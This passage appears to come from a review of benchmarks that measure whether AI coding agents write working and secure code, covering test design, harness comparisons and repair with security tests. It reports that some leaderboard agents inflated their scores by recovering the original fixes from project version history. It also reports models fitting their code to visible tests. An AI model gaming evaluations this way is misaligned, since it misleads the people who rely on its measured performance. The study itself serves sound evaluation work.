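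GPT-5.4 completed 54% of the tasks in the SWE-agent harness and 93% in OpenCode, but the share of its finished code that was secure stayed at around a third. SWE-agent limited each task to 200 model calls and 30 minutes, whereas OpenCode allowed an hour and didn't limit steps. The harnesses differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra time to run and revise code.

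Public leaderboards include more models, but some of their scores are badly inflated. The top three joint rates on the SusVibes leaderboard ranged from 36.5% to 48.0% when Compagna examined them. In most of the tasks these agents had apparently solved securely, they had recovered the original fix, typically from the project's version history. Counting those tasks as failures reduced the rates to between 1.5% and 5.5%. The agents' true rates are probably somewhat higher, since they might have solved some of those tasks without the original fix. The SusVibes researchers now remove the version history from the containers.

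Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a separate leaderboard, uses the older task set with checks for this kind of copying. The company sells security tools for coding agents, so it has an interest in the problem, but its results are close to those of Le and colleagues. Cursor, a commercial coding tool, had a functional pass rate of 84.9% with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its joint rate was 24.0% with GPT-5.5, the highest on the leaderboard, but only 11.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. Of the solutions that passed the functional tests, therefore, 28% were secure with GPT-5.5 and 13% with Claude Opus 4.6.

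Hyrax (2026) reports that Endor Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and found that 59.8% of its solutions were functional and 19.0% were both functional and secure, so about 32% of the functional solutions were secure. AI companies have released stronger models since then, so none of these scores measures what the best current agents can do.

Agents leave in some flaws that are easy to reveal by running the code. In Compagna's report, the joint rate on injection tasks averaged 5.9% across the 13 combinations of harness and model. Agents did better on text-matching patterns that an attacker can stall with crafted input, where the best joint rate was 50%. Those flaws often have a routine fix, such as a simpler pattern. One run with a hostile input is usually enough to expose an injection flaw, so the low rate suggests missing attacks or oracles more than a basic limit on what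 execution can reveal.

When the agents' results are pooled, 162 of the 179 tasks that Compagna scored have a working solution from at least one of the 13 combinations, but only 59 have one that is also secure.

### Do the tests reject safe code?

Security tests taken from one project's fix may fail a solution that is safe in a different way. Jinja, a Python template library, had a flaw that let attackers add attributes to a web page by putting spaces in a name. The security test for this task required an error message containing "Spaces are not allowed". Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a broader check that rejected the malicious name, but the test failed it because its error message said that the name contained an invalid character. Compagna found 21 tasks with tests like this among the original 200 and excluded them from the scores.

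To address the same problem, SusVibes had five software engineering experts review its security tests. They judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original fix instead of the security property, 44.0% checked the right property but might reject some safe solutions, and 49.5% fully allowed for alternative safe solutions. The faulty tests were rewritten where possible, and 186 tasks remained after a second round of checks.

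The objection was justified for the first version, where the problem affected about half of the tests to some degree, but correcting it made little difference to the results. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the secure share rose from 17% on the original tasks to 21% on the corrected ones in SWE-agent, fell from 25% to 22% in OpenHands, and stayed at 14% in Claude Code. The comparison is rough because the functional rates also changed, but the secure shares should have risen sharply if overly strict tests had caused most of the failures. Compagna's exclusions also had little effect. The joint rate for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet was 7.5% on all 200 tasks and 7.8% on the 179 that remained.

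The experts reviewed the tests but not the rejected programs, so some secure programs may still fail the tests. *AuraForge* (2026), a project that builds training tasks for coding agents, uses a method that could reduce this risk. One agent reads the public record of a vulnerability, without access to the code, and states the property a secure program must have. It deliberately doesn't list possible defences. A second agent writes tests for that property and uses the historical fix only to confirm that the tests fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one.

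Errors in the other direction are also possible, because a solution could pass the tests for one past flaw and still contain another. So the reported joint rates may be too low in some cases and too high in others.

### How much depends on the benchmark

The same model can look much safer on easier tasks. On CWEval, about 70% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's working functions were secure. On SusVibes, according to Endor Labs, Cursor with the same model produced working code for 73.2% of tasks and code that was both working and secure for 15.1%, so only about 21% of its working solutions were secure. A SusVibes feature has to fit into a project with roughly 160,000 lines of code, while a CWEval task involves a single function. SusVibes also includes only features that human programmers got wrong. These scores don't show how much each difference matters.

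Low joint rates also occur outside Python. *SecureVibeBench* (first called SecureAgentBench), by Chen, Huang and colleagues, has 105 C and C++ tasks from 41 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The tasks recreate the situations in which human developers introduced vulnerabilities, to make comparisons between people and agents fairer. The best agent produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks, close to the best results on SusVibes, even though the languages and many of the weaknesses are different.

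### Copying insecure code

Working in a large project also exposes an agent to other people's mistakes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in the security of similar code nearby. In the first experiment, agents built 96 web applications in folders that already held other finished applications. The agents didn't need the existing code, but when it was insecure, the joint rate fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbouring code.

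The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects. The researchers deleted a piece of code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary protection or lacked it. When it lacked the protection, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. A solution counted as correct if the project compiled, so the experiment shows that agents can copy a flaw into code that compiles, but not how many of the vulnerable solutions would have passed functional tests.

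Agents copied vulnerabilities more often when told to follow the existing style and less often when warned about existing code, but neither instruction removed the difference.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain their choices, they attributed them to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the comparison between secure and insecure projects supports this one. The reviews took place after the code was finished, so they don't show that the agents noticed the flaws while writing. They do suggest that many of the agents knew enough to catch the mistake, and that nothing in the original task led them to use that knowledge. Deng and colleagues' experiment with self-review suggests that simply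 asking for a review may not be enough to get agents to use it.

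## Do agents write safer code when they run it and test it themselves?

Many of the agents in SusVibes didn't write security tests, though they were free to. In one trial, two agents were told to write their own functional and security tests. A smaller share of their working code was secure than when the same models answered once, with a reminder about security, but differences in the prompts may explain much of the drop. Other experiments also give little sign that self-testing makes working code safer.

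### Web servers under attack

The tasks in that trial come from *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025). Each task asks for a backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server, stores the data and answers requests. The benchmark pairs each of 28 scenarios, such as a forum or a shopping cart, with each of 14 programming frameworks in six languages, giving 392 tasks. The model gets a formal description of the requests the server must accept and the replies it must give. The tests mostly send requests to the running server, so the same tests can grade a backend written in Python, Go or Rust.

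In one scenario, the server is a calculator that receives an expression as text and returns the answer. The functional test sends "3 + 4 - 2" and expects 5. The easiest way to pass is to hand the text to a function such as Python's `eval`, which runs whatever it receives as code. One exploit therefore sends a command instead of arithmetic and checks whether the server ran it. Another sends 10**10**10, which would tie up the server if computed, and checks whether the server refuses it.

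Security experts wrote the exploits and refined them using sample solutions written by GPT-4o and people. Each scenario has exploits for an average of 3.3 CWE types. Some exploits also inspect data the server saves, for example by searching its database for insecurely stored passwords.

Vero and colleagues first had 11 models write each backend without running any code. OpenAI's o1 had the highest functional pass rate, at 62%. o3-mini had the highest rate of programs that both passed the functional tests and resisted the exploits, at 37%. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

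Vero and colleagues ran Snyk Code, a commercial static analyser, on 237 working programs from o1 to see how much the exploits had missed. Snyk Code correctly flagged seven programs for flaws that the exploits had missed, but it missed 64 programs that the exploits had broken.

### Generating the tests automatically

A later paper, *AutoBaxBuilder* (Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), found that the exploits missed more than this. It presents a system that writes BaxBench-style scenarios, functional tests and exploits without human help. GPT-5 runs the process and tries the tests on sample backends from four models.

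The main difficulty is that when a program fails a test, either the program or the test could be wrong. The system first has GPT-5 repair failing programs using only the run logs, without the test code, so that it can't simply fit the programs to a faulty test. GPT-5 then compares every program and test with the scenario's description and combines those judgements before changing any program or test.

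Exploits go through a stricter check. GPT-5 runs an exploit on a sample backend, then makes a second version of the backend with the vulnerability added or removed. It makes this change from a description of the vulnerability, without seeing how the exploit works. The system keeps the exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one. SusVibes checked its security tests in a similar way, by running them on the code before and after a real fix.

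Von Arx and colleagues generated new tests for the 28 original scenarios and compared them with the experts' tests. The two sets of functional tests agreed on 80.9% of solutions, and some of the disagreements came from mistakes in the original tests. The generated exploits marked more than twice as many solutions as insecure as the experts' exploits did. A manual audit of all 71 generated exploits found only one that was unsound, which suggests that the increase didn't come mainly from rejecting safe code. The generated exploits often covered more forms of an attack or more weaknesses. However, of 2,227 working solutions, 164 passed the generated exploits but were broken by the original ones, mostly because the generated exploits didn't check for passwords stored as plain text.

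Generating a new scenario takes about two hours and costs less than $4. The researchers used the system to make 40 new scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results on them, with a functional pass rate of 83% and a joint rate of 36%.

### One answer against a full harness

In an appendix, von Arx and colleagues describe the trial of self-testing, in which they gave the original BaxBench scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and to GPT-5 in Codex. Both agents could run code over many steps, and the researchers told them to write their own tests "to verify the correctness and security" of the result. For comparison, they had the same models answer once without tools and told them to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities.

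As in the SusVibes tables, each cell gives the functional rate, the joint rate and, in brackets, the secure share.

| Tests used for grading | Model | One answer | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% / 70% (88%) | 81% / 54% (67%) |
| Original | GPT-5 | 57% / 52% (91%) | 74% / 59% (80%) |
| Generated | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% / 54% (69%) | 77% / 49% (64%) |
| Generated | GPT-5 | 62% / 48% (77%) | 75% / 57% (76%) |

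The secure share fell in all four comparisons, although the last drop is so small that it may be due to rounding. GPT-5's joint rate rose by seven to nine points because many more of its programs worked. On the original tests, the proportion of its programs that worked but were vulnerable also rose, from 5% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost no working programs, and its joint rate fell on both sets of tests.

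GPT-5's secure share may have fallen because the extra tasks it solved in the harness were harder to solve securely. Its functional pass rate on the original tests rose by 17 points. If its programs for the other tasks stayed as secure as before, about two-fifths of the newly working programs were secure. This explanation doesn't fit Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose secure share fell by 21 points while its functional pass rate on the original tests rose by only one point.

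The different prompts are a more likely cause there. Only the single-answer condition included the general security reminder, and an earlier experiment in BaxBench suggests that these reminders matter a lot. Vero and colleagues ran an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 351 tasks with and without the OpenHands harness. Both conditions used the same three levels of security advice, the most detailed of which named the vulnerabilities to avoid.

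| Security advice | Model alone | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% / 32.9% (61%) | 59.5% / 31.8% (53%) |
| General reminder | 45.5% / 34.5% (76%) | 47.7% / 35.1% (74%) |
| Specific vulnerabilities | 41.0% / 35.4% (86%) | 45.9% / 39.0% (85%) |

Inside the harness, the general reminder raised the share of secure code from 53% to 74%. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 responds similarly, leaving out the reminder could explain the whole drop in the later trial. The instruction to test for security may have replaced some of the reminder's effect, but evidently not all of it.

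The harness made little difference to the secure share when both conditions got the same advice, but it lowered the share when neither got any. Vero and colleagues find the last row more encouraging, because naming the vulnerabilities raised the joint rate by 7.2 points in the harness but by only 2.5 points for the model alone. However, the agent started from a lower secure share and ended at about the same one as the model alone, so its larger gain doesn't show that its finished code was safer.

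These results don't prove that self-testing does harm. The 2026 trial covered only two models, each in a different harness, and their developers have since released stronger ones. But telling an agent to write security tests did no more to increase the share of secure code than adding one sentence of advice to a single request, and it used far more computation.

### Why an agent's own tests can miss its mistakes

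An agent that misunderstands what a program should do is likely to repeat the mistake in its tests. Suppose an agent building a forum wrongly assumes that any logged-in user may delete any post. It writes one test that tries to delete a post without logging in, and another in which Bob logs in and deletes Alice's post. The forum refuses the first request and allows the second, as the agent expected. Both tests pass, so the agent appears to have evidence that its access control works.

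The second test misses the flaw and also records it as correct behaviour. If somebody later adds a check that only the author may delete a post, the test will fail. An agent that trusts its tests might then remove the check.

Testing researchers knew about this problem before coding agents were common. Older tools such as EvoSuite generate tests by running a program and recording its results as the expected ones. These tests are useful for detecting later changes, but they pass even when the recorded results are wrong. Language models might do better, since they can often infer a function's purpose from names and comments.

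Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four models on code from 24 Java projects. They put small faults into working code, then asked the models to write assertions (the lines in a test that state the expected result) or judge existing ones. The models were more likely to write assertions that matched what the code did than what it was meant to do. When judging existing assertions, they were right less than half the time in some conditions. Descriptive names improved their performance by up to 15%, which suggests that they used the names to work out what the code was for.

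Those models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so the error rates are weak evidence about current agents. But *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) still describes writing assertions for intended behaviour as a fundamental challenge. It adds that a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and counts towards coverage. Anyone who rates generated tests by whether they pass and by their coverage will therefore rate such a test as good.

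An agent may also know about a risk but test only its most familiar form. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) found this in *DualGauge* when they audited failed programs. Their benchmark has 307 tasks in Python, C++ and JavaScript, each a plain description with no existing code or tests. In nine of ten failures to control hostile input, the program had a defence, such as a length limit or a list of banned words, but it didn't cover the attack.

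When an agent wrote such a partial defence, its own checks often passed, so it had no reason to revise. The agents mainly used their extra steps to fix servers that wouldn't start, port conflicts and missing imports, all of which an ordinary run makes obvious. OpenHands revised its code on only 15% of the Python tasks, and on those it fell further behind Codex, which ran the same model. Those tasks may have been harder, but the revisions evidently didn't make up for that.

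An agent could get more from its own tests by using checks like AutoBaxBuilder's. It could write the tests from the request before reading its code, or make a deliberately vulnerable copy of the program and confirm that the security test fails on it. In the forum example, the vulnerable copy would let Bob delete Alice's post, but the agent would think to make that copy only if it already suspected the flaw. A separate model can write the attacks instead, as in Le and colleagues' experiments.

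### Do other comparisons agree?

Three other benchmarks test models with and without a harness. One is DualGauge. Another, *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), uses 792 tasks from BaxBench and an older benchmark, SecCodePLT. It tests GPT-5 alone and in three harnesses, then uses one of these, Aider, with a wider range of models on the SecCodePLT tasks. The third, *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025), has 318 tasks that involve filling in a missing part of a C or C++ function in a real project. Developers' tests check whether the code works, and an input that once crashed the project checks whether it is secure.

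The table shows averages for each comparison, with the model alone first and the harness second.

| Comparison | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawal and colleagues: GPT-5, three harnesses | 62% → 68% | 51% → 52% | 83% → 76% |
| Rawal and colleagues: 16 model settings, Aider | 66% → 86% | 52% → 61% | 79% → 71% |
| Patir and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 26% → 12% | 7% → 3% | 29% → 23% |
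| Shen and colleagues: 15 pairs of model and harness | 48% → 66% | 30% → 44% | 64% → 67% |

Rawal and colleagues' results closely match the BaxBench pattern. With Aider, the joint rate rose in 15 of the 16 settings, but the secure share fell in all of them. When Rawal and colleagues split each task into three successive requests that added to, changed or reorganised the code, the harnesses lost their advantage. GPT-5 alone averaged a joint rate of 39.7%, against 34.2% to 36.2% in the three harnesses, and its working code was still more likely to be secure. The agents sometimes confused files or made faulty tool calls, and these errors accumulated from one request to the next.

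In DualGauge, the Claude Code harness also reduced the functional rate. Patir and colleagues suspect that Claude Code is better suited to editing an existing project than to starting from a short description. Few of its programs worked, so the share of those that were secure is uncertain, and in C++ that share rose. Comparing the other two agents, Codex and OpenHands, is more informative. Both used GPT-5.4 and could run code, but about 55% of Codex's working programs were secure, compared with 35% for OpenHands, so the ability to run code can't explain the difference. OpenHands spent over half its actions on work such as listing folders and searching for project instructions, which was useless in an empty workspace.

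Shen and colleagues' results partly disagree. The joint rate rose in all 15 pairs, and the secure share rose in 11 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's secure share rose from 60% alone to 68% in Claude Code and 81% in Aider, but stayed at about 59% in OpenHands. GPT-5's secure share fell from 73% alone to 64% in OpenHands. Shen and colleagues note that most of the average gain in the joint rate still came from code working more often.

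The agents probably did better because they could explore the whole repository, while the models alone saw only the unfinished function and five others chosen by a text search. The missing code often needs a check on the size or state of some data, and the information for that check may be in another file. BaxBench tasks start with no existing code, so agents don't have this advantage there. Shen and colleagues also found that agents still used names that didn't exist, which broke compilation. Compiling the code would have revealed those errors, so many of the agents probably either didn't compile it or failed to fix the errors.

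All of these comparisons change several things at once, because a harness not only lets the model run code but also changes its prompt, how it edits files and how much of the project it can read. Rawal and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of execution by stopping Aider from automatically running the shell commands the model suggested, while leaving the rest of the harness in place.

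| Model | Secure share with commands | Secure share without commands |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76% | 73% |
| o3 | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 69% |

In these single-request results, the differences are small and go both ways. The functional pass rate also changed by less than three points for every model, so running commands accounts for little of Aider's large advantage in working code. It also doesn't seem to explain the drop in the secure share. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from good tests, because an agent can run many commands without trying an attack. When Rawal and colleagues gave Aider the benchmark's own tests and let it retry, its joint rate rose sharply.

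## Does it help to give the agent security tests?

Giving a model security tests usually makes it more likely to write code that both works and resists attack. In a controlled experiment on 31 Python tasks, Liang and colleagues found that the tests raised the share of programs passing both functional and security checks by 18 or 19 percentage points on average. The gain was about the same whether the model was shown the tests before writing or only told about failures afterwards. However, up to 19% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones.

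Aider's joint rate also rose sharply when it could retry against its benchmark's tests, but the same tests were then used to grade the result. Liang and colleagues built a test-running program called SecTDD to keep testing for feedback separate from testing for grading.

### The tasks and their tests

Nine of the tasks come from CWEval, 11 from SALLM (a set of security-sensitive Python prompts), and 11 from CodeGuard+ (a benchmark that grades function and security together). The tasks cover 16 CWE types, and each asks for a single function or a small component. The models were four versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Not every model attempted every benchmark, so the results cover nine model-benchmark pairs. Each model attempted each of its tasks five times under each condition, for 2,705 runs in all.

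Every task has visible and hidden tests, and both sets check whether the code works and is secure. Liang and colleagues divided the tests by type of behaviour or attack, so that code fitted to the visible tests wouldn't automatically pass the hidden ones.

SALLM and CodeGuard+ lacked tests that could be divided and run in this way, so the researchers made their own. As in CWEval, they checked the tests for each task against one secure program and one that worked but was vulnerable. Each program had to give the same results in three runs. AI models then reviewed each set of tests, and three doctoral students in software engineering checked every set that passed. AI models had also proposed some of the secure programs, so a misunderstanding shared by the models could have gone unnoticed, though the human review makes that less likely.

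### Starting from the same program

In each run, the model wrote a complete program, and SecTDD ran the visible tests on it. In the repair conditions, if a test failed, the model received a message describing what went wrong and rewrote the whole program. It could revise at most twice, and it stopped as soon as all the visible tests passed.

The main conditions were these:

| What the model sees before writing | Feedback after a visible failure | First program |
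|---|---|---|
| The request | None | New |
| The request and all visible tests | None | New |
| The request | Raw logs of every failure | Copied from the first row |
| The request | Structured messages | Copied from the first row |
| The request and all visible tests | Structured messages | Copied from the second row |

The last column shows the most important control in the experiment. Liang and colleagues saved the first program and gave an identical copy to each repair condition, so any later difference must come from the revisions. This matters because models write different code each time, even from the same prompt. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 programs right without feedback. In a separate batch, it happens to get 50 right at the first attempt, and feedback raises that to 55. Comparing the final scores would suggest that feedback fixed 15 programs, when it fixed only five.

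The copying also makes it possible to count individual changes. An average rise of five programs could come from five repairs, or from 15 repairs and ten regressions, and a developer would want to know which. Most comparisons of agents with and without a harness can't show this because the two sides start from different code.

This control can't be used for tests that the model sees before writing, because they are meant to change the first program. Results with these tests show how scores differ between two sets of programs, but not whether the tests fixed any particular program.

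### Tests the model sees before writing

Showing all the visible tests in advance raised the joint rate on the hidden tests by an average of 19.3 points across the nine pairings. The rate rose in seven pairings and fell in two. The table shows six of the nine, including both where it fell.

| Model | Benchmark | Request only | Tests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | CWEval | 22.2% | 73.3% |
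| Qwen3.6-27B | SALLM | 60.0% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SALLM | 52.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeGuard+ | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SALLM | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | CodeGuard+ | 89.1% | 81.8% |

The largest gain is somewhat weaker evidence, because Liang and colleagues used the nine CWEval tasks while developing their method. The gains of about 30 points on SALLM are better evidence, because the team did not use those tasks during development.

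Security tests probably help because they specify a requirement more precisely than a general warning does. On CWEval, a reminder to write secure code raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's joint rate from 28.9% to 44.4% but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 22.2% to 11.1%. All three models did better when given only the functional tests, so part of the benefit came from clarifying what the program should do. They improved further when given the security tests as well.

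Each rate comes from 55 programs, so Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost only two successes and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost four, which could easily be chance. The result for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is still worrying because more of its programs worked after it saw the tests, but the share that passed the hidden security tests fell from 74.5% to 56.4%. It may have used the tests mainly as examples of correct output.

In one SQL injection task, a program that the model wrote with the tests in view passed all of them but failed a hidden test of whether the data stayed intact. The program it wrote in a matching run without tests passed that hidden test. The tests may not have caused the failure, because the model wrote the two programs separately.

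### Tests that guide repair

When the model started from the request alone, 252 of its 465 programs failed at least one visible test and so received feedback. A repair here means the first program failed at least one hidden test and the final one passed them all. A joint regression is the reverse.

| Starting point and feedback | Programs | Received feedback | Repaired | Joint regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
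| Request only, structured messages | 465 | 252 | 80 | 0 |
| Request only, raw logs | 465 | 252 | 83 | 3 |
| Tests first, structured messages | 330 | 47 | 18 | 0 |

The 80 repairs amount to an average gain of about 18 points across the nine pairings, close to the 19.3 points gained by showing the tests in advance. Feedback required less than one extra model call per program on average, because many programs needed no revision.

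One repair involved cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a script in somebody else's browser. The first program displayed the page correctly but failed hidden tests that used HTML entities and characters that break out of an attribute. After receiving a message about one visible failure, the model wrote a version that passed every hidden test, so its defence also covered attacks it hadn't seen.

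Forty of the 80 repairs were of this kind, where a working but vulnerable program became secure and kept working. The benchmarks differ a lot in this respect:

| Benchmark | Received feedback | Repaired | Working before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 113 of 135 | 44 | 38 |
| SALLM | 118 of 220 | 32 | 2 of the 36 on SALLM and CodeGuard+ together |
| CodeGuard+ | 21 of 110 | 4 | (included above) |

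Outside CWEval, nearly all the repaired programs had also failed a functional test. So the clearest evidence that security tests make working code secure comes from CWEval, which the researchers had used in development.

Structured messages caused no joint regressions, which is encouraging, but repairs can also do harm in other ways. A joint regression is possible only when a program passes every hidden test and fails a visible one, since otherwise it has no joint success to lose or receives no feedback. The published counts imply at least 29 such programs, and structured feedback broke none of them. It did cause eight programs to fail functional tests they had passed before, and raw logs did the same to 15. Most of these failures don't count as joint regressions because the programs weren't secure to begin with.

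The experiment also lacks a condition in which the model tries again after a failure without learning what failed. Some of the 80 repairs might have come from the extra attempts alone, with the visible tests used only to determine when to stop. Because the conditions started from the same first programs, we can attribute the repairs to the repair loop, but we can't tell how much the content of the messages contributed.

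### Structured messages and raw logs

A structured message listed at most two failures, with security failures first. For each, it gave the test's identifier and type (functional or security), a description of the property the program should have, and the end of the output. The raw version contained the logs of all failures in a fixed order.

Structured messages and raw logs worked equally well. Of the 465 programs, six succeeded only with structured messages, six succeeded only with raw logs, and 453 had the same outcome with both. On CodeGuard+, Liang and colleagues also tried sending the raw log of a single failure chosen at random. All three kinds of feedback gave the same joint rate, 78.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 94.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That benchmark produced so few failures that the format could make little difference.

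Putting security first seems to have hurt in one path traversal task from SALLM. With raw logs, the model produced a working, secure program after one revision. With structured messages, it used both revisions, and its final program resisted the attacks but failed a hidden test that deleted a file in a nested folder.

Research on ordinary bugs also gives mixed results on how much detailed feedback helps. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment on 394 faulty Python programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 66.6% of them after seeing test output and 62.5% after being told only that the code was wrong. On a new set of 50 Java programs with logical errors, the message that the code was wrong worked slightly better than test output, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. These results concern older models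 and don't cover security, where the missing requirement may be much harder to guess. They do show why an experiment on feedback should include an uninformative message for comparison.

### When every visible test passes

Liang and colleagues measured how often faults escaped the visible tests, using what they call the test-feedback overfitting rate (TFOR). If J_vis(c) means that program c passes all the visible functional and security tests, and J_hid(c) means the same for the hidden ones, then

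TFOR = Σ 1[J_vis(c) and not J_hid(c)] / Σ 1[J_vis(c)]

The expression 1[…] equals one for a program that meets the condition in brackets and zero otherwise, and both sums run over all programs. The rate is therefore the share of visibly successful programs that fail a hidden test. The last column below is calculated from the other counts.

| Condition | Pass all visible tests | Of these, fail a hidden test | TFOR | Pass all tests |
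|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 213 | 12 | 5.6% | 201 |
| Tests first | 389 | 73 | 18.8% | 316 |
| Request, then repair with raw logs | 360 | 49 | 13.6% | 311 |
| Request, then repair with structured messages | 360 | 50 | 13.9% | 310 |

Each row has 465 programs. The first condition has the lowest rate, but fewer than half of its programs passed the visible tests. Showing the agent the tests first more than tripled the rate, but 115 more programs passed everything. Showing the tests is therefore better for a developer who wants as many good programs as possible, though a developer who accepts every program that passes them would accept 73 faulty programs instead of 12.

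A passing result also means less once the tests have influenced the code. In the first condition the model never saw the tests, so they were an independent check, and about 94% of the programs that passed them were sound. The repair conditions left the 213 programs that had passed at once untouched, so structured feedback must have helped another 147 to pass. Of those 147, 38 (26%) failed a hidden test, more than four times the rate among programs that passed without help. The repaired programs probably came from harder tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

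One CWEval program was supposed to check whether a web address belonged to a trusted site. It passed all the visible tests, then failed hidden ones that used deeply nested subdomains, encoded punctuation and login details placed before the site's name. For example, a browser given "https://trusted.com@evil.com" treats "trusted.com" as login details and goes to evil.com. None of the visible tests tried these forms, so the repair loop had no failure to act on.

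DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results on CodeGuard+ are the clearest case. The model saw the tests in advance, and all 55 programs it wrote passed them, so the repair loop sent no feedback and allowing more revisions would have changed nothing. Liang and colleagues write that five of the programs failed the hidden tests, but their table implies that ten did, of which five worked but were vulnerable and five resisted the attacks but didn't fully work.

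The full CodeGuard+ results show how differently two models can use the same tests. Each cell gives the functional rate, the joint rate and, in brackets, the share of working code that is secure.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 80.0% / 76.4% (95%) | 92.7% / 89.1% (96%) |
| Request, then structured repair | 87.3% / 78.2% (90%) | 94.5% / 94.5% (100%) |
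| Tests first | 89.1% / 87.3% (98%) | 90.9% / 81.8% (90%) |
| Tests first, then structured repair | 90.9% / 89.1% (98%) | 90.9% / 81.8% (90%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best when it wrote from the request and saw only its failures, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did best when it saw the tests first. When Qwen started from the request alone, its repairs mostly got more programs working, and the secure share fell, as in several of the harness comparisons. Each percentage is based on 11 tasks, so a change on one or two could account for many of the differences.

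### How firm are the results?

None of the comparisons between conditions reached statistical significance. Liang and colleagues counted each of the 31 tasks, rather than each of the 2,705 runs, as one piece of evidence, because five attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. For each comparison, they calculated the average change on every task, then worked out how often an overall change that large would appear if the direction of the change on each task were random. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the smallest p-value was 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

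Such a test can detect an effect only if several tasks change. If five tasks improve and the rest stay the same, the probability that all five would change in the same direction by chance is 2 in 32, or about 6%. The lack of significance is therefore only weak evidence against an effect. The paired counts support the narrower conclusion that repair loops with good tests can fix some insecure programs. The average gains of 18 and 19 points are much less certain as predictions for other tasks.

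The choice of tasks can also inflate the gains. In an early trial on CodeGuard+, Liang and colleagues saw a large improvement on three tasks, which they had chosen because the first programs failed or triggered feedback. When they included all 11 suitable tasks, only 21 of 110 programs triggered feedback and four were repaired. They left the early trial out of their main results, but other studies that test only on known failures tend to overstate the value of repair for everyday work.

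The choice of models also limits the findings. Two were small coding models from 2024, and the other three ran with their reasoning mode switched off. A stronger model might infer the general rule behind a failing test, or might pass the visible tests on the first try and get no feedback. The models also worked on small, standalone pieces of Python, and SecTDD ran the tests for them. By contrast, a coding agent can investigate a failure, search the project for similar code and add its own tests.

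### Exploits as tests in real projects

Iranmanesh and colleagues studied larger programs. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, running in the Claude Code harness, to fix 101 publicly reported vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. The agent received a description of each weakness and its location, but not the official fix. In one condition, it wrote a patch from this information alone. In another, it also had a working exploit that the patch had to block. In the full version, the researchers' system kept searching for new exploits that got past the patch, and the agent had to block those too.

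People had written separate exploits for grading, and the agents never saw them. These exploits worked on the vulnerable version of each project, and the official fix blocked them.

| What guided the patch | Average share of hidden exploits blocked |
|---|---|
| Description only | 78.1% |
| Description and one exploit | 80.9% |
| Description, one exploit and any later ones | 84.7% |

The first exploit added 2.7 points, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.29). It improved the result for ten vulnerabilities and worsened it for three. In two of the three, the agent failed to produce a working exploit, so the system never reached the repair stage and scored zero. The later exploits added another 3.8 points (p = 0.002), improving ten results and worsening none.

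A single test can even narrow a repair. The third loss was CVE-2018-17297, a flaw that lets a crafted archive write files outside the folder where it is unpacked. The agent closed several routes to the flaw when it worked from the description, but only the route the exploit used when it was given an exploit to block. The search for further exploits found none, so the patch stayed narrow.

In 41 of the 101 runs, the system found a new exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. A test suite containing only the original exploit would have passed in all 41. This count may overstate the number of separate gaps, because the system confirmed that each new exploit worked but not that it differed in substance from the earlier ones. With three other models, the proportion ranged from 31% to 47%, so the problem isn't specific to Claude Haiku 4.5.

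### When the tests themselves are wrong

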